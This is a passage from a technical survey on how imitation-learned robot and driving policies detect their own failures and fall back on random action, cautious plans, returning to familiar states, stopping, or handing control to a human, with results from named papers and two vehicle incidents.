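The method uses each run's highest score because a single score above the threshold sets off an alarm. If steps were independent, a threshold that 5% of single steps exceed would set off at least one alarm in 92% of 50-step runs.

The number of calibration runs limits how strict the guarantee can be. With ten runs, the lowest false-alarm rate it can support is 1 in 11, or about 9%. Agia had only ten calibration runs for each real-robot task, as did Römer and colleagues. Agia's target was 5% and Römer and colleagues' targets ranged from 1% to 10%, so most were stricter than ten runs can support.

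The guarantee holds only on average over the possible batches of calibration runs, so an unlucky batch can give a threshold that produces more false alarms. It also covers only false alarms, so a detector that never raises an alarm satisfies it while missing every failure. Guaranteeing that the detector will catch failures would require calibrating on failed runs as well.

The guarantee also assumes that future successful runs resemble the calibration runs. New lighting, a new object or a retrained policy can break that assumption, so the guarantee can lapse in the altered scenes where the agent might need it. Using the same runs to train the detector and set its threshold also breaks the guarantee, because the detector tends to give low scores to runs it was trained on. If an agent stops when either of two detectors raises an alarm, their false-alarm rates can add up, so two detectors at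 5% each may together reach 10%. Requiring both to raise an alarm keeps the rate at or below 5%.

### How recent detectors perform

Most recent detectors combine several signals or add new information. FIPER, by Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only if both the error from random network distillation and the scatter of the plans are too high over a window of recent steps. Sentinel, which Agia describes, raises an alarm if either STAC or the vision-language model flags a failure. Hide-and-Seek reads internal features.

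FoMo-FD, the surgical detector by Huang and colleagues, checks whether the scene responds to the robot's commands as it should. Its model learns from successful demonstrations how the camera's view changes over four steps, given the recent images and the commands sent to the robot. The detector's score measures how poorly the view that follows fits what the model learned.

| Detector | Test | Recall | False alarms | Balanced accuracy | Average time of alarm |
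|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER | Five tasks, simulated and real | 91% | 35% | 78% | 30% of the way through the maximum run length |
| Sentinel | Pushing a chair, 20 real runs | 100% | 10% | 95% | 9.6 seconds into the run |
| Hide-and-Seek | OpenVLA on simulated tasks new to the detector | not given | not given | 83% | near the start of the failure |
| FoMo-FD | Four surgical exercises, wrist camera | 96% | 2.5% | 97% | 1.0 second after the failure began |

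The rows can't be used to rank the detectors, because the tasks and the accepted false-alarm rates differ. Park and colleagues averaged their results over target false-alarm rates of 15%, 20% and 25%, while Huang and colleagues aimed for 5%. Each detector also did well in a test that its own developers designed. When Park and colleagues ran STAC and the plan-scatter score on their own tasks, both scored between 60% and 63% on tasks new to the detector, compared with 83% for Hide-and-Seek.

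FIPER's 35% false-alarm rate is far above its targets of 1% to 10%. The main results use a separate threshold for each time step, which the guarantee does not cover. With a type of threshold that the guarantee covers, recall fell to 72%, the average alarm came later (at 47% of the maximum run length instead of 30%), and false alarms fell to 16%, which is still above target. One likely reason is that many of the successful test runs took place in deliberately altered scenes. Another is that Römer and colleagues trained and calibrated the detector on the same runs, which they acknowledge departs from the theory.

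Combining Sentinel's two parts helps most when they catch different failures. In the tests where STAC alone caught 44% of failures, adding the vision-language model raised that to 93% and increased the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points. The chair result is encouraging, but it comes from only ten failed and ten successful runs.

Hide-and-Seek lost less accuracy on new tasks than novelty scores did. With OpenVLA, its balanced accuracy was 85% on tasks it had trained on and 83% on others. The accuracy of a nearest-neighbour distance, which Park and colleagues adapted to use failed runs as well, fell from 76% to 64%. On a real robot arm, Hide-and-Seek scored between 91% and 97%. Its accuracy fell further with another policy, π0.5, on a harder simulated benchmark, from 86% on familiar tasks to 71% on new ones.

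FoMo-FD has the best figures, from 320 failed and 80 successful runs, but they depend on where the camera is. Recall was 96% with a camera on the wrist and 46% with a fixed camera. Huang and colleagues caused 230 of the failures themselves, for example by moving the needle or forcing the gripper open. With the wrist camera, recall was 99% on those failures and 88% on the 90 that the policy produced unaided. The 88% is probably the better guide to ordinary use. All the demonstrations came from one operator, and the tissue was synthetic.

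### Harmless novelty, hidden danger and late alarms

A detector can raise a false alarm when a new state is harmless, as with the oddly sized boxes that the robots closed anyway. FIPER tries to prevent this by raising an alarm only when both of its signals agree. When Römer and colleagues let either signal raise the alarm, the detector caught essentially every failure but also flagged 95% of the successful runs. Detectors that rely only on novelty scores should raise more false alarms as policies learn to handle more altered scenes.

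The opposite error is to miss a dangerous state that looks familiar. Huang and colleagues made the cameras repeat old frames while a robot inserted a small tube called a shunt. Each frame looked normal, so random network distillation caught none of the ten failures. FoMo-FD caught nine with the wrist camera and all ten with the fixed one, because it uses the robot's commands and the view should have changed when the arm moved. A version without the commands caught only two with each camera. Huang and colleagues point out that a simple check for repeated frames would probably have done as well as FoMo-FD.

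Other hidden dangers have no simple check. In the earlier example of two doors, one of them locked, the agent can't see which one is locked, but its view is completely familiar, so a novelty score would stay low. The entropy of the plans would probably stay low too, because they would split neatly between the two doors, just as they do when both options are good. Entropy therefore can't distinguish an agent that doesn't know which door is locked from one that can safely choose either.

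Even a correct alarm may come too late to act on. When the box-closing robots failed by moving erratically under normal conditions, STAC raised an alarm after about 7 seconds on average, and the vision-language model after about 21. Agia assigns the vision-language model to failures such as stalling, which usually don't need an immediate response.

How early a detector gives warning also depends on how it adds up its scores. STAC keeps a running total, and Römer and colleagues found that running totals identify failed runs largely because those runs last longer. This can give high accuracy with little warning. Adding up only the most recent steps gives earlier alarms, but more false ones. Römer and colleagues also report a measure that gives less credit for later alarms. An alarm 30% of the way through the maximum run length gets 0.7 of a point, and one at the end gets nothing.

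FoMo-FD's delay averaged one second but varied widely between failures. The alarm came 0.07 seconds after simulated blood covered the camera, 0.44 seconds after the robot dropped the needle, and 3.4 seconds after the start of a failure caused by an unusual initial needle position. An alarm after a drop is too late to prevent it, but can still stop the arm from carrying on without the needle.

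## Acting at random

An agent acts at random when it picks each action by chance, usually with the same probability for every available action. It needs no model of the task, so it can do this in any state. It also makes no systematic mistakes. Suppose a robot faces four buttons, one of which opens a door while the others do nothing. A policy that has learned to press a wrong button will keep pressing it, because the scene doesn't change and the policy gives the same output each time. A robot that presses at random opens the door within ten tries 94% of the time. But if one of the other three buttons causes irreparable damage, the robot is as likely to press that one first as the one that opens the door.

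Many reinforcement learners discover what works by trying random actions. Under the common *ε-greedy* rule, the learner usually takes the action it currently rates best, but with probability ε it takes a random one. If the random action brings more reward than expected, the learner will choose it more often, so one good discovery can make up for many wasted steps. A deployed imitation agent usually receives no reward, so it cannot tell whether a random action was good. If its policy is fixed, it also cannot learn from the result, and it runs the same risk the next time it is in an unfamiliar state. Ponnambalam and colleagues accept that learning algorithms get much of their power from exploration but consider random actions impractical where safety is critical.

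### A corridor with a hazard at one end

A small example shows the risk of acting at random. A corridor has cells numbered from 0 to $n$. Cell 0 is familiar, and cell $n$ has a stairwell. Falling down the stairwell is an *irreversible error*, a mistake after which no later action can restore what was lost. The agent starts in cell $k$ and moves one cell left or right at each step, with equal probability.

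Let $p_k$ be the chance that an agent in cell $k$ reaches familiar ground before the stairwell. After one step it is in cell $k-1$ or cell $k+1$, so

$$p_k=\tfrac12\,p_{k-1}+\tfrac12\,p_{k+1},\qquad p_0=1,\quad p_n=0$$

Each value is the average of its two neighbours, so the values lie on a straight line from 1 down to 0, and $p_k=1-k/n$. The same reasoning, with one step added each time, shows that the agent takes $k(n-k)$ steps on average to reach either end.

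With $k=3$ and $n=10$, the agent reaches safety before the stairwell 70% of the time, and the walk lasts 21 steps on average. An agent that knows the way needs three steps and never falls. Moving the stairwell to cell 100 raises the chance of safety to 97% but lengthens the average walk to 291 steps.

Even a small bias in direction makes a large difference. In the ten-cell corridor, an agent that steps towards safety 60% of the time reaches it before the stairwell in 96% of walks, while one that steps towards the stairwell 60% of the time does so in only 28%. Whether random action beats a wrong model therefore depends on how the model is wrong.

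Most robots also move in more than one dimension, which makes them less likely to return to a familiar state by chance. On an unbounded three-dimensional grid, a random walker that starts one step from home has only about a 34% chance of ever reaching it, even with no hazards. The comparison with a robot arm that has six or seven joints is loose, because the arm's movement is limited, but random movement is unlikely to bring the arm back to a particular pose soon.

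### How small risks add up

In the corridor, the agent is in danger only in the cell next to the stairwell. Elsewhere, every step may carry some risk, for example when an arm moves at random among glasses. If each step has an independent probability $q$ of causing an irreversible error, the chance of at least one such error in $T$ steps is

$$1-(1-q)^T$$

If each step has a 1% risk of error, the chance of at least one error is about 63% over 100 steps and passes 50% at step 69. A robot that chooses an action 50 times a second takes 100 steps in two seconds. To keep the total risk over those 100 steps to 1%, the risk per step would have to be about 1 in 10,000.

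The formula applies to any agent, but acting at random tends to raise both $q$, because the agent does not steer away from dangerous places, and $T$, because it takes longer to get anywhere. At a risk of 1% per step, an agent that needs three steps to reach safety runs a total risk of 3%, while one that needs 21 steps runs a total risk of 19%.

### What happens to an agent that never stops exploring

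Much of reinforcement-learning theory assumes that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that an agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved a theorem about what happens without that assumption.

Their theorem concerns agents that learn from reward and eventually do as well as possible in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. In the strong version of this requirement,

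$$V^*(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}(h_{<t})\to 0$$

with probability 1 as time $t$ goes on. Here $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened so far, $V^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected future reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and $V^*$ is the best that any policy could achieve from the same point. This is a lenient standard. An agent at the bottom of a pit satisfies it if no policy could get out.

Even so, for any given event, such an agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose access to it. Losing access means that, after some time, no recognisable situation keeps recurring in which the agent could cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated. Cohen and colleagues say "incapacitated" because self-destruction takes so little ability that an advanced agent incapable of it must have lost a great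 deal.

The proof assumes that no course of action in the real environment leads to near-maximal reward for ever. Suppose the agent tries a risky manoeuvre a finite number of times and then gives it up. Some other computable environment matches everything the agent has seen, but in it one more try would bring maximal reward for ever. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it must try again, and the same argument applies after every further try. If each try destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$, its chance of surviving $N$ tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which shrinks to zero as the tries continue without limit.

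The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It does not establish when the disaster will happen, and it does not apply to agents that can rule out some environments in advance or that settle for less than eventual optimality. For example, AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises its expected reward across all computable environments, may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk.

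Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified agent that can always take a safe reward of 0.5 or try an action that may have begun to give a reward of 1. At the start, trying the action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, trying again would lower its expected value to at most about 0.46, so it should stop.

An ε-greedy learner is not asymptotically optimal in this general sense either, because it can miss patterns that show up too rarely, and a cloned policy has no such guarantee. But the last step of the proof applies to any agent that keeps acting at random forever. With four actions available, such an agent performs any given three-step sequence once in 64 attempts on average. If it keeps returning to a situation where some three-step sequence has at least a fixed, nonzero probability of causing a disaster, the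 disaster will eventually happen with probability 1. Later theory reaches a similar conclusion about agents that guess and never ask for help. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that explores only by handing control to a mentor.

### Acting at random and doing nothing

Acting at random differs from not acting, although neither uses the learned policy. In the corridor, an agent that stands still in cell 3 cannot fall, but it also cannot get back. Standing still is clearly better than a 30% chance of falling if someone will come to fetch the agent, but otherwise the agent never finishes its task.

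Doing nothing also means different things on different machines. A command of zero velocity holds a robot arm in place, but zero motor force may let it drop. A car with zero steering and zero throttle keeps rolling in a straight line. In a system that settles when left alone, like the one Simchowitz and colleagues simulated, random commands that average to zero may do little more than add jitter. Random action and inaction differ most when an agent is standing still and needs to move, because then only a new action can help.

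### Policies that get stuck

Cloned driving policies often stop and fail to start again. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, named this the *inertia problem*. In the recordings, a stationary car, say at a red light, is almost always still stationary at the next moment. The network therefore learns to associate low speed with not accelerating, and it may ignore the light when it turns green. Spencer and colleagues describe a similar feedback from a policy's own previous action. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) treats both as cases of one "copycat" problem.

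Codevilla and colleagues attributed a failed episode in the CARLA driving simulator to inertia if the car stood still without using the throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. They trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the share of such failures rose with the amount of data. They then trained the network to also predict the car's speed from the image, so that it would rely less on the measured speed. In a new town with new weather, this raised success from 66% to 90% without traffic but only from 54% to 56% with regular traffic, and some cars still got stuck.

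One reason for the smaller gain may be that traffic already helps stuck cars. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports that a stalled car can start again when the vehicles around it move, because their movement changes the policy's input. On an empty road the input stays the same, so a policy that always gives the same output for the same input keeps the car stopped. Similarly, a robot that bumps into a wall, returns to its previous position and chooses the same action again will keep repeating the cycle unless something disturbs it.

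Engineers can supply the disturbance themselves. The driving system in *TransFuser* (2022) uses a rule called *creeping*: if the car has not moved for 55 seconds, which is longer than it should have to wait at a red light, the controller sets a target speed of 4 metres per second for 1.5 seconds. A random action might eventually have the same effect, but the designers chose the direction, speed and duration of creeping, and the rule does not apply if the laser scanner detects anything in a small area in front of the car.

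A car that starts moving more readily may also crash more readily, and *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives this as a reason to study inertia and collisions together. The pattern appears in two of the policies that Codevilla and colleagues trained, which differed only in their random seed. One used more throttle and hit more vehicles, while the other tended to stop and ran out of time more often.

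Robot arms get stuck as well. Human demonstrators often pause before a difficult movement, and a clone may copy the pause without ever ending it. In *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) detect when the joints have barely moved for a while, then command a position partway back towards the arm's starting pose (40% of the way in simulation). As with creeping, the move has a fixed direction. Without retraining, this raised success rates by 5 to 10 percentage points on two-armed tasks in simulation. On a real task, plugging in a connector, it added 15 to 35 points, but in tests of only 20 trials.

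Li, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, use random noise to get a stalled robot moving. Their robot sometimes stalled because its commands had become too small to overcome friction. Their method adds noise only when successive plans hardly differ. The noise goes into a rough draft of the next plan, which a diffusion policy then refines into the movement the robot carries out. They report that this cut the average length of an episode by 59%. Since the learned policy still produces every final movement, this is evidence for small, well-timed disturbances, but it is little evidence about whether to replace the policy with random commands.

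### Noise while the expert demonstrates

Random disturbances can be more useful before deployment, while the expert is still in control. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds noise to the expert's commands during the demonstration. The robot strays a little, the expert corrects it, and the recording includes the recovery. The training data pair each state with the command the expert intended, without the noise.

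The noise should resemble the mistakes the clone will make. Laskey and colleagues therefore collect some demonstrations, train a policy on them and compare its commands $\hat\pi(s)$ with the expert's commands $\pi^*(s)$. They estimate the covariance of the errors,

$$\hat\Sigma=\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{t}\bigl(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\bigr)\bigl(\hat\pi(s_t)-\pi^*(s_t)\bigr)^{\top}$$

and draw the noise for the next demonstrations from a normal distribution with this covariance, scaled to the total error they expect from the final policy. If the clone errs mostly to the left and right, the noise pushes mostly to the left and right.

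In one test, four people taught a robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle behind other groceries. Each policy learned from 40 demonstrations. Plain behaviour cloning succeeded 49% of the time and DART 79%. With twice as much noise, DART's success rate fell to 72%, perhaps because people found the robot harder to control. In simulated walking tasks, untuned noise of equal strength in every direction worked poorly and produced unsafe policies.

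DART also keeps the robot out of bad states during training. With a simulated humanoid, the noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5%, while the half-trained policies that DAgger ran earned over 80% less than the expert. But the expert must be able to correct each push from the noise, so the method does not suit situations where one push could cause an irreversible error.

Later theory supports the approach. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, noise in the demonstrations can keep errors from growing exponentially. The proof requires noise that can push the system in every direction, which is a strong condition. The noise also leaves a drift roughly proportional to its variance, so doubling the noise's standard deviation roughly quadruples the drift.

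*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes a further complication when the expert's actions depend on more than the current state. A policy trained on such data may need recent history to infer what the expert was doing, but that history now includes the random pushes, which can hide the expert's intention.

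## Cautious plans, returning to familiar states, and stopping

Unlike random action, three other fallbacks use the agent's data or engineers' knowledge of the machine, and they don't need a human while the agent runs. The agent can choose a plan that is acceptable under each of several models, return to a state the expert visited, or switch to a simple controller that engineers trust, which for many machines just means stopping.

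### Choosing a plan that no model rejects

An ensemble can help choose an action as well as raise an alarm. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained several networks on random samples of the same driving data. Each network estimates how likely the expert would be to follow a plan $y$, which is a list of future positions, in a scene $x$. Their method, *robust imitative planning*, rates each plan by the lowest score that any network gives it and picks the plan with the best rating:

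$$y^*=\arg\max_y\;\min_k\;\log q_k(y\mid x)$$

Here $q_k$ is the estimate from network $k$. When the car has a destination, a further term favours plans that end near it.

Suppose one network scores a sharp left turn −1 and another scores it −9, while both score a gentle left turn −3. A car that relied on the first network alone would turn sharply. The worst-case rule compares −9 with −3 and picks the gentle turn. Averaging the scores also picks the gentle turn here, but it is less strict. If the second network had scored the sharp turn −4, the sharp turn's average would have been −2.5 and the car would have turned sharply, while the worst-case rule would still have picked the gentle turn.

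Filos and colleagues tested both rules in CARNOVEL, a set of scenes in the CARLA driving simulator. The networks learned from a program driving in one town and were then tested on roads unlike any in that town. The table gives the percentage of trips that reached their destination without an accident or traffic violation. The "best case" column shows a deliberately optimistic rule that judges each plan by the highest score any network gives it.

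| Scenes | One network | Best case | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual turns | 74 | 69 | 84 | 87 |
| Hills | 70 | 75 | 98 | 88 |
| Roundabouts | 20 | 6 | 38 | 42 |
| Busy town | 47 | 51 | 65 | 63 |

These results are from 2020 and are weak evidence about current driving systems, but they are useful evidence about the rules. Both cautious rules did better than a single network in all four groups, and neither was clearly better than the other. With standard errors of 11 to 14 points, the gain on unusual turns could be due to chance. Optimism did the most harm at roundabouts, where the roads differed greatly from those in the training town.

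Like an alarm based on disagreement, this rule fails if all the networks make the same mistake. The car also needs a good plan among its options. When Filos and colleagues limited the choice to 64 fixed plans based on the expert's driving, planning ran about 20 times faster, but the method no longer helped in unfamiliar scenes.

Even the worst-case rule failed on more than half of the roundabout trips, and Filos and colleagues concede that caution is not always enough. They found that disagreement among the networks was a useful warning four seconds before a crash, so they built a second version that asks a human driver when disagreement is high.

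### Finding a way back in the expert's data

Robust imitative planning chooses the best plan it can find from the car's current state. RECO, by Ponnambalam and colleagues, instead sends the agent back to a state that the expert demonstrated, where it can copy the expert again.

In their taxi example, the state consists of the taxi's column $x$ and row $y$, the passenger's location and the passenger's destination. Suppose the expert never drove through the taxi's current cell with this passenger and destination, so the demonstrations contain no action for that state. But the expert did drive through the cell on a different job, and that route crosses the one the expert took for the current job. The taxi can follow the other job's route until it meets the current job's route, then switch.

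RECO finds such routes automatically by dropping the variables that do not matter for getting back. Here it keeps $x$ and $y$ and ignores the passenger and destination, because neither affects where the walls are. One recorded move from a cell therefore provides information about 20 states, one for each combination of passenger position and destination.

Next, Ponnambalam and colleagues turn the return into a planning problem that a computer solves before deployment. The agent earns a reward of 1 when it reaches a demonstrated state, and nothing anywhere else. It may use any move that appears in the simplified data. A move that does not appear there ends the attempt with no reward, so the plan never relies on guesses about untried moves. Each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.95, which makes shorter routes worth more. If the nearest demonstrated state is $n$ moves away along known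 routes, the current state has a value of

$$V(s)=0.95^{\,n}$$

The value is about 0.81 at four moves, about 0.70 at seven, and zero if no route exists. The agent can therefore check whether it has a way back before it moves. It copies the expert in demonstrated states, follows the route back where the value is above zero, and asks the supervisor everywhere else.

In the 500-state test, RECO came close to the expert's performance after about 80 demonstrations, with almost no calls for help. The taxi that only copied and asked still called in 60% of episodes after 150 demonstrations. In an earlier test on a ten-by-ten grid with 3,600 states, Ponnambalam and colleagues found that RECO called in fewer than 10% of episodes even with few demonstrations, while the simpler agent called in over 60%. These figures count episodes with at least one call, so they don't measure how much of the supervisor's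 time each episode took.

Ponnambalam and colleagues also tried a cruder method, in which the taxi copied the expert's action from the nearest recorded cell. It never asked for help and performed very badly, even after they had tuned it as well as they could, probably because it doesn't check where an action leads. A move that is right in one cell may run into a wall in the next, or send the taxi back to the cell it just left. RECO uses the same recordings but links the moves into a complete route.

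### What a safe return depends on

The route is reliable only if each relevant action has the same effect on the variables RECO keeps, whatever the values of those it drops. In the taxi problem, a designer can't keep the column and drop the row, because walls block some sideways moves in certain rows. For a robot arm, dropping the variable that records what the gripper is holding could be a mistake, because a path that is clear for an empty gripper may not be clear for one carrying a long pipe.

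Ponnambalam and colleagues rely on someone who knows the task to choose suitable variables, although a designer can also check a choice against the data. Several choices may be valid. Keeping only the row requires few demonstrations, but it lets the taxi return only to demonstrated states in its own column. Keeping the row, column and passenger's position gives routes closer to what the expert would do, but it requires more data. Dynamic RECO, the version of RECO with the fewest calls, solves a separate return problem for each choice. In each state, it then uses the solution that keeps the most information among those that have a route.

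The guarantees are weaker when states are continuous. No two positions match exactly, so the agent needs a distance threshold to decide which states are familiar, and a trained network has to predict where each move leads. In the published 2021 version, if the agent finds no route, it goes back to following its learned model, even though it was looking for a route because the model may be wrong there. In the 2020 workshop version, the agent asked the supervisor instead.

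When the task was steering around walls and the expert's starting positions were restricted, continuous RECO outperformed the plain clone once it had enough data, though it also levelled off below the expert. Without that restriction, it had no noticeable advantage. Returning to familiar states is most useful when demonstrations leave large gaps but still show how to move through them.

### Returning with a learned model of the world

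RECO plans its whole route before deployment. *Get Back Here* (Cideron, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2023) introduces POIR, in which the agent instead searches for a way back to familiar states while it runs. POIR uses a *world model*, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action.

At each step, POIR takes the clone's suggested action and adds small random changes to make 4,000 candidate sequences of five actions. The world model predicts the states that each sequence would lead to. In one version, POIR scores each sequence by how close those states are to the expert's recorded states:

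$$R=-\sum_{h=1}^{5}\min_i\lVert \hat s_{t+h}-s_i\rVert$$

The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, then repeats the search from its new position. The search tests the random changes only in the model's predictions, so the robot doesn't have to try each one.

Cideron and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks with a robot arm, using 200 human demonstrations per task. When the arm started in more varied positions than in the demonstrations, POIR placed a can in a bin 20 to 30 percentage points more often than an ensemble of clones. POIR also retried failed grasps, although nobody had programmed it to do so, whereas the clone would carry on as though it held the object.

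But the world model learned from the same demonstrations as the clone, so its predictions are also less reliable in unfamiliar states. Looking only five steps ahead limits how far its errors can build up, but the search may then miss a long detour. Further training on 500,000 steps of the robot's own experience improved the results. With the largest changes in starting position, one version of POIR then succeeded about 50 percentage points more often than the ensemble on two of the tasks. That much practice is easy to get in simulation, but safety-critical work is difficult precisely because it rules out such exploration. The tests also gave the robot 10 to 14 exact numbers to describe each scene instead of camera images.

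### Rewinding a robot arm to a checkpoint

*Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler way to return to familiar states that works with cameras and real robots. When something goes wrong, the robot arm returns to a position it passed earlier in the same run and tries again. The method needs no retraining and no examples of failure.

It detects failures by checking whether successive plans agree, much as STAC does. At each step, the policy predicts a chunk of future actions $\tilde A_t$, and the computer compares it with the running plan $\hat A_{t-1}$ built from earlier predictions. The score is the average squared difference over the steps that both cover:

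$$\text{TIDE}_t=\operatorname{mean}\bigl[(\hat A_{t-1}-\tilde A_t)^2\bigr]$$

Unlike STAC, which needs many sampled plans at each moment, this score needs only one, so it also works with policies that always give the same output for the same input. Zheng and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that about one frame in 1,000 from ten successful runs exceeded it.

That limit applies to single frames, so a long run could still easily set off a false alarm. In practice, the detector flagged only 2% of successful runs on average across six real tasks, and it caught 92% of failures. When Zheng and colleagues lowered the threshold so that 5% of frames exceeded it, balanced accuracy fell from 95% to 51%, because harmless changes of plan between subtasks also set off the alarm.

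Where the robot can return is mostly decided before deployment. A vision-language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, marks moments in each demonstration when the robot has clearly completed part of the task, such as just after a grasp. For each of these *checkpoints*, the computer stores the policy's internal features from the most typical demonstration. While the robot works, the computer compares the policy's current features with each stored set. Once the similarity to a checkpoint has not risen for 30 steps, the computer counts that checkpoint as passed and saves the robot's joint position from the moment of closest match.

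After an alarm, the arm moves straight to the joint position for the latest suitable checkpoint. The computer then deletes the old plan, so it cannot influence the new one, and restarts the policy. If somebody has undone earlier work, for example by reopening a drawer, the scene will look more like an earlier checkpoint, and the arm can return to that one instead.

Zheng and colleagues ran each of six two-armed tasks 20 times without interference and 20 times with a person disturbing the objects until part of the task failed. The method raised the average success rate from 66.7% to 80.0% without interference and from 18.3% to 76.7% with it. Success improved least on towel folding, from 60% to 65% without interference and from 20% to 55% with it. The detector caught only half of the failures on that task, because the policy's plans for cloth vary even when it is succeeding.

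A further comparison separated the effects of the detector and the checkpoints. With a different detector and the same checkpoints, the robot still succeeded in 67.5% of the disturbed runs. With the original detector but no checkpoints, the arm backed up only until the alarm cleared, and success fell to 20.8%, little better than with no recovery. The arm had stopped on the same path that led to the failure, so a state that no longer triggers an alarm is not necessarily a good place to restart.

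Rewinding moves the arm back, but it doesn't restore the rest of the scene. If a cup has rolled out of reach or broken, the arm returns to a familiar pose but the scene remains unfamiliar. In the tests, a person disturbed the robot's work by nudging objects and reopening drawers, which left the tasks possible. The arm also needs a clear straight path back, which it had in all these tests. When that path is blocked, Zheng and colleagues suggest retracing the arm's recent movements or using a motion planner.

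The policy must also be able to finish the task from the checkpoint. If it fails for the same reason every time, returning repeats the failure. Zheng and colleagues ran their simulated tests on three tasks that the policy already completed more than half the time, and left out tasks such as serving a coffee mug, where it succeeded in 6% of runs. Success on the three tasks rose from 57% to 73%.

When the agent has a clear way back to a familiar state, a false alarm wastes only the time it takes to return and redo part of the task. So engineers can accept more false alarms from a detector that sends the agent back than from one that calls a person.

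### Switching to a controller that engineers already trust

Engineers sometimes know a safe policy for unfamiliar states, although RECO assumes they don't. In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, Richter and Roy (2017) used one on a robot that steered by camera. A learned network drove the robot in familiar surroundings. When the view was unlike the training images, the robot switched to a cautious behaviour that did not depend on the network.

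An *autoencoder* controlled when the robot switched. This network compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the image from them. It learns to do this for the training images, so a poorly rebuilt image suggests that the scene is new. In familiar surroundings, the robot travelled 50% faster than it did with the cautious behaviour alone. In new surroundings, it lost that speed advantage but could safely collect images for further training.

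A false alarm here causes a period of slow driving. Missing a new scene matters more, because the learned network stays in control until there is an alarm. The backup also has to work in the new scene, and one that steers by painted lane markings is no help on a dirt road. Switching may not help if the fault is in a sensor that both controllers use. *Fare* (2025) addresses this with a navigation policy that also identifies the cause of a failure, such as a faulty sensor or an obstacle moving close by, so that the response can depend on it.

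The robot also has to switch to its backup while the backup can still work. Richter, Vega-Brown and Roy explain that a planner that looks only a short way ahead must consider what the robot can do once the plan ends. Designers often meet this requirement by making sure the robot can always make an emergency stop or enter a holding pattern that it can repeat indefinitely, like an aircraft circling before landing.

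This requirement limits how fast a robot can go. If it brakes at $a$ metres per second squared and can see that the next $d$ metres are clear, then, ignoring reaction time, its speed must stay below

$$v=\sqrt{2ad}$$

A robot that brakes at 5 m/s² and has 10 metres of clear view can travel at up to 10 metres per second and still stop within the space it can see. At a blind corner with 2.5 metres of clear view, the limit is 5 metres per second. A robot that assumes something may be behind every corner will be safe but slow, which gives engineers a reason to use a learned policy in familiar places.

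### Stopping, and when it is dangerous

On many machines, the backup controller just stops the machine. *Anytime online novelty and change detection for mobile robots* describes how a robot can either avoid an unfamiliar place or stop and get human help. Stopping needs no model of the task and gives the supervisor time to respond. It is a good choice for a slow robot on a warehouse floor. But a drone would fall if it switched off its motors in the air, and a two-legged robot may fall if it freezes mid-step.

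An automated vehicle that can't or shouldn't finish its trip should reach a *minimal risk condition*, which SAE International's engineering standard J3016 defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. At Level 3 of the standard's scale of automation, a human in the vehicle must be ready to take over when the system prompts them. At Level 4, the system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Depending on the circumstances, the vehicle may stop in its lane or first leave the flow of traffic.

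Stopping can minimize risk without eliminating it, because a stopped car can still be in danger or cause harm. On 24 November 2022, a Tesla on the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge moved into the far-left lane and slowed abruptly from about 90 to about 30 kilometres per hour. The crash that followed involved eight vehicles and injured nine people. The driver told police that Tesla's Full Self-Driving software was in control, and US government records show that a driver-assistance system was active within 30 seconds of the crash. The crash shows that sudden braking in fast traffic can be dangerous, but it isn't clear evidence of a fallback going wrong, because the public record doesn't establish why the car braked.

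Braking gently and leaving the road reduces that danger, but the vehicle must keep driving for longer with whatever problem made it stop. It must find a suitable place, check that the way there is clear and perhaps change lanes. An agent that has lost track of its surroundings may do each of these badly. A proof that stopping is safe must assume that a halted machine does no harm, which is rarely true in traffic. Even a stop that hurts nobody may block the street until remote staff can move the car.

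Moving to a better stopping place caused serious harm in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Cruise said that its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. In many collisions, pulling over keeps a damaged car from blocking traffic or being hit again. Here the car should have stayed where it was, but to choose correctly it would have had to detect the person underneath it. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how the software responded after a crash.

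## When to hand control to a human

An agent that returns to familiar states or stops still handles the situation alone. *Deferral* hands a decision, or control for a period, to the supervisor, who may know what to do in states the recordings never covered. It helps only if the handover comes early enough to prevent a failure and handovers are rare enough for the supervisor to keep up. In a *human-gated* system, a person watches and decides when to take over, while in a *robot-gated* system, the agent decides when to ask.

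### DAgger and the cost of labelling every state

Both designs grew out of DAgger, a training procedure by Ross and colleagues in which the expert labels the states the agent visits. A half-trained agent may reach states that a better one never would, so the engineer can also let the expert control a share $\beta$ of the steps and reduce that share each round.

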